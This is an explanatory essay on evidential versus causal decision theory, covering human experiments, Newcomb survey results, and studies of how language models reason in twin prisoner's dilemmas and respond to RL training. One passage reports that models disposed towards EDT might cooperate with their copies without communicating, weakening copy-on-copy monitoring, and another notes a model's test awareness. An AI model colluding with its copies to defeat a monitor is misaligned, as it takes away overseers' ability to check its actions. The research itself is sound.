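Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the disjunction effect again by asking players what they expected the other person to do, instead of telling them what that person had done. The effect also appeared in an asymmetric version of the dilemma and in a game that wasn't a dilemma. Players in an asymmetric game face different choices, so they have less reason to treat their own choice as a sign of the other player's. This favours Shafir and Tversky's view that at least part of the explanation is that people don't think the possibilities through.

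### Expecting others to act as one does

The psychologists Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger have defended the evidential explanation. They argue mainly that people project their own preferences and intentions onto others who seem socially close to them. According to Krueger (2008), most people strongly expect members of their own group to act as they do, but have little idea what outsiders will do.

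A player who thinks this way expects her choices to correlate more strongly with those of her own group than with those of outsiders, so she might cooperate within the group and defect against everyone else.

In *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Acevedo and Krueger (2005) found evidence that people playing the game reason evidentially about human opponents but not about non-human ones. Projection predicts this, since a machine isn't much like the player, but so does ordinary kindness, since most people see less reason to be kind to a machine. In other experiments, people kept reasoning evidentially when a second task occupied their attention, and stopping took considerable effort. They also seemed unaware of doing it, which suggests that evidential reasoning in people is more like a habit than a theory they have adopted.

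Reputation is another possible motive. *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that people see cooperators as more moral than defectors, and that cooperators see themselves as more moral too. It also found that players who project their attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate, independently of concern for reputation or self-image. Whether projection causes cooperation is still uncertain, because someone may first decide to cooperate for moral reasons and then assume that other decent people will do the same.

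### Who takes one box?

Answers to Newcomb's problem vary even more than behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier results and adds two experiments. It reports that 652 readers answered *Scientific American*, compared with 148 in Gardner's early count, and that almost three-quarters of them favoured one box. In the first controlled study, by MacCrimmon and Larson in 1979, 17 of 19 people favoured one box. Shafir and Tversky wanted to make it clearer that the choice couldn't affect the prediction, so they described a computer program that made its predictions from an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 65 percent still took one box.

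| Group | Number of people | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Scientific American* readers** | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| **MacCrimmon and Larson's participants** | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| **Shafir and Tversky's participants** | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| **First online experiment** | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| **Second online experiment** | 92 | 34% | 66% |
| **Philosophers, 2020** | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| **Decision theorists, 2020** | 48 | 21% | 73% |

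Both online experiments described a game show whose host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already put $1 million in the contestant's bank account if it predicted that the contestant would refuse the offer. The second version added a sentence saying that the machine bases its predictions on information it collects about contestants before they arrive. Support for refusing the $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box, fell from 85 percent to 34 percent.

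*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes much of the change to the added sentence, which makes it harder to imagine that the choice causes the earlier prediction. If this is right, many ordinary one-boxers are causal reasoners who have misunderstood the problem. But the experimenters also recruited people through a different website and asked four comprehension questions instead of two, which drew attention to the outcomes in which the machine is wrong. They excluded about 71 percent of participants in each experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. The experiments are good evidence that presentation matters, but they don't show which change mattered most. Shafir and Tversky's computer program was meant to remove the same misunderstanding, and most of their participants still took one box.

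The experimenters also asked people which choice they would prefer to learn they had made if they woke up the next morning unable to remember. The causal theorist James Joyce distinguishes how good an act is as news from how good it is as a choice. A two-boxer who accepts this distinction should hope to learn that they took one box, since that would mean they were rich. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken both. Most people who choose as CDT recommends therefore don't seem to have its usual justification in mind, though some may have thought they were being asked which choice they approved of.

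Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, although they have usually met the arguments on both sides. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39 percent of those who answered the question about Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, and 31 percent towards one. Another 31 percent gave a different answer, such as that they were undecided, and 714 people skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it.

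Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 percent of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21 percent chose one. In a narrower sample of departments, only specialists in aesthetics and in Greek and Roman philosophy preferred one box, and those groups had 14 and 17 members. The post calls the decision theorists' answer an astonishing mistake, but it could equally be that the people who have studied the problem most are the most likely to see through a tempting error. Causal theorists may also be more inclined to enter the field, or students may adopt their teachers' view.

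### Copies that really exist

The twin in the prisoner's dilemma is a philosopher's invention when the players are human. A company can run a thousand copies of a language model at once and give two of them the same prompt. The copies may still choose differently, because a model usually generates its answer partly at random. What two copies share is the *probability* of cooperating. If that probability is *p* and the random parts are independent, each copy's average payoff in the twin prisoner's dilemma is:

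*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × (−1) + (1 − *p*)*p* × 2 = *p*

A model that always cooperates therefore averages 1 against its copy, and one that always defects averages 0.

A team at Redwood Research created a set of questions called DTBench to find out how models reason about such problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test understanding and have objectively correct answers. For instance, a model might have to work out what CDT recommends in an unfamiliar scenario. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing would get 40 percent right. The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box, and have no agreed answers.

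Models that do better on the first set tend to agree more with EDT on the second. Across all the models tested, the correlation between skill and rejecting CDT's answers is about 0.8. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models alone and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in attitude that skill accounts for, which is about 94 percent among Anthropic's models and 30 percent among OpenAI's.

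The gap between the two companies is a reason to be cautious about concluding that better reasoners discover that EDT is right, because a discovery that depended only on skill should show up about equally in both companies' models. Among Anthropic's flagship models, the attitude also has a correlation of 0.97 with release date, so anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next would fit just as well. But the pattern isn't limited to Anthropic, since the correlation among all the other models is still 0.78.

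Every model may have the same slight bias towards EDT, with skilled models expressing it more consistently because they understand the scenarios. A comparison of questions about the same scenario counts against this explanation, because a model's overall skill still helped to predict its attitude after accounting for how well it understood that scenario.

Training text may also be responsible. Much of the writing on these problems comes from LessWrong, where most people favour one-boxing, and Anthropic may have trained its later models on more of it. Other developers' models could then have picked up the same attitude from training on Claude's output. Models may also defer to whichever authority a prompt brings to mind. In one informal test, Claude Fable took two boxes by default, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think. This small change in wording had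 a large effect, as in the game-show experiments.

### Anthropic's own evaluation

Anthropic ran the benchmark on its recent models and found the same link between skill and agreement with EDT, as reported in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Both skill scores and agreement with EDT also rose when the models used more computing to think before answering.

This result is harder to attribute to differences in training, because a model that thinks for longer is still the same model. But it doesn't prove that careful thought leads to EDT, because longer thinking also gives a model more opportunity to recall what people have written about the problem and to work out which answer the questioner expects. Later measurements on newer models were too noisy to show much about the effect of thinking time.

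When Anthropic looked at the written reasoning, it found that EDT might not be the theory its model favoured. With the maximum amount of thinking, Mythos 5 mentioned functional decision theory in most of its answers to the attitude questions. In 102 cases it worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Cases | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| **FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT** | 90 | The answer of FDT and EDT in all 90 |
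| **FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT** | 12 | The answer of FDT and CDT in 10 |

Only the 12 cases in the second row can distinguish a preference for EDT from a preference for FDT, because the two theories give the same answer in the rest. These cases suggest that the apparent growing preference for EDT is mainly a preference for FDT. However, the sample is small, and Anthropic had no expert judgments of what FDT recommends, relying instead on the model's own conclusions about the theory.

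One of the 12 was a version of XOR blackmail, with a $150 million scandal in place of the termites and a demand for $100 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay because paying would only manage the news. But it also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they recommend refusing, and wrote that this was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the result. The response shows that the model knew the paper's recommendation, but not whether it agreed with it.

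Anthropic has a practical reason for measuring these attitudes. Models disposed towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which would make it riskier to use one copy to monitor another. The same disposition could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

### Models told how similar their opponent is

A model's answers about Newcomb's problem may not predict what it does in a game. Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour directly by having nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were those of the twin prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to each, so mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection earned each 1. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score for how similarly it and its opponent reasoned about the same strategic problem. They raised this score from 0 to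 100 percent in steps of 10 and collected ten answers at each step.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. They all reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, they defected essentially every time.

Two newer models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, even at a score of 100 percent, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. The ninth model, the much older GPT-4o, mixed cooperation and defection at every score.

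The models' reasoning helps explain the switching points. Several treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, but they made different assumptions about what it would do otherwise. Most assumed that it would defect, which puts the threshold for cooperating at 50 percent. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. The models' actual switching points only roughly match these thresholds.

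The models also responded appropriately when the payoffs changed. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which doesn't change the ratio of cost to benefit, made no real difference to their choices. Giving each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates lowers the similarity threshold for cooperation from 50 to 20 percent. With larger benefits of this kind, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity scores reached 10 to 30 percent. So the models weren't just responding to the word "similar". Their behaviour roughly fits the similarity equilibrium that Kundu and colleagues developed, and fits it better when the models do more reasoning.

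It doesn't look like generosity either. Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons in each answer. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason throughout, whereas concern for both players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers. This is clearer evidence of motive than psychologists usually get from people, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what determined its answer.

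### Scores that mean nothing

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether five models could distinguish a relevant similarity score from an irrelevant one, by telling them where the score supposedly came from. Seven of the sources were existing tests, such as expert-level academic questions, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires. Two others were sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls, which are irrelevant because a 90 percent match between two models' coin tosses is no evidence of whether they will both cooperate.

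Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated them as noise, but when the random score reached 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected as usual. Three of the nine original models (Gemini, Grok and Qwen) sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. People can make similar mistakes. In a 2004 experiment that Kundu and colleagues cite, people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

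Models also overrate their similarity to each other when they judge it themselves. The experimenters showed each model another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked how similar the two were. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with the resulting scores. On the academic questions, scores based on actual agreement between their answers were so low that the models almost always defected, with an average payoff of 1.02. With their own similarity judgments, they averaged 1.62 because those scores were much higher.

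The players do earn a higher payoff, but because both made the same poor estimate. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score will lose to any opponent that ignores the score, and a dishonest third party could invent one to manipulate both players. This weakens the case for treating the models as competent evidential reasoners. They often calculate correctly with the score but don't reliably check whether it measures anything relevant. Their developers may fix this, since the experiment used mostly small or inexpensive models and prompted them for little reasoning.

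### Training Kimi to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an August 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that cooperated with similar opponents. Researchers trained it on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces many answers and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one version, two market stalls run by copies of the same model each decide whether to hold their price or cut it.

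For each prompt, Kimi produced a group of 16 answers. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. The payoffs were the same as in the original twin prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose *k* of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer faces *k* − 1 cooperators and 16 − *k* defectors, so its grade is (2*k* − 17)/15. A defecting answer faces *k* cooperators, so its grade is 2*k*/15. The defecting answer's grade is always higher by 17/15, or about 1.13.

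| Answers that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 1 | – | 1 |
| **12** | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| **8** | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| **4** | −0.6 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| **0** | – | 0 | 0 |

In any group that contains both cooperation and defection, the training makes defection more likely, even though the group's average grade falls as defection spreads. This happens because the grading compares each answer with the others in its group while holding those others fixed, just as a causal agent holds its twin's choice fixed while it considers its own. The effect stops only when all the answers in a group are the same, because every grade then equals the average. A method that compared the averages of whole groups would favour cooperation.

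After 70 rounds of this training, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards CDT would occur about once in 190,000 tries. The net change of 22 answers was about a third of those that had agreed only with EDT.

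The training rewarded Kimi's choices in games and included no abstract questions about decision theory, but Kimi's stated opinions moved in the same direction as the rewarded choices. Kimi called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in none of 20 answers before the training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The new opinion depended on the question's wording, though. When asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no every time, before and after the training.

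One benchmark question mentions a 2013 survey in which LessWrong users preferred one box to two by about nine to one, and asks whether this makes the model favour EDT or CDT. Training raised the share of Kimi's answers favouring CDT from 12 to 25 percent. In an earlier trial run, one answer favouring CDT called the forum's users "amateurs". Further tests suggested that Kimi hadn't become more hostile to LessWrong in general. Answers favouring CDT tended to disparage the forum even before training, and training made these answers more common.

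The researchers chose a simple set-up that would produce the effect cheaply, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model directly on twin prisoner's dilemmas. Training with several agents could create a similar pressure by accident, but it might be much weaker, and other training could override it. The experiment therefore shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size in the models people use. Before the training, when Kimi favored a non-causal theory, it was mostly FDT or UDT rather than EDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 answers.

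### Why behaviour can't settle the dispute

Most decision theorists take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, while the most skilled language models tend to take one, so either side can cite experts. Agreement among experts is good evidence when they reach their conclusions independently and their record on similar questions can be checked. But decision theorists learn from one another, and language models learn from overlapping texts, so the answers within each group are not fully independent. DTBench can test whether a model understands what each theory recommends, but a model can understand both theories and still favour the wrong one.

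Kimi's training changed the model's opinion by rewarding one kind of choice, without giving it a new argument. If rewards can move a model towards CDT regardless of whether CDT is true, other models may have come to favour EDT or FDT for reasons that are also unrelated to whether those theories are true.

Comparing payoffs doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists either. A model that always cooperates earns more against its copy than one that always defects, but in every mixed group of Kimi's answers, the defectors earned more than the cooperators. Both sides accept these facts but disagree about which comparison a single agent should use when it chooses. They have the same disagreement about why two-boxers in Newcomb's problem aren't rich.

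Experiments are more useful for estimating how a particular opponent will behave, which matters under any of the theories. An evidential agent that meets GPT 5.4 mini should defect, since that model defected at every similarity score. Gemini 3 Flash cooperates when shown a high score, but an agent that knows which score Gemini was shown can already predict its choice. The agent's own choice then adds almost no evidence, so the correlation strength is close to zero and the agent should defect against Gemini too.
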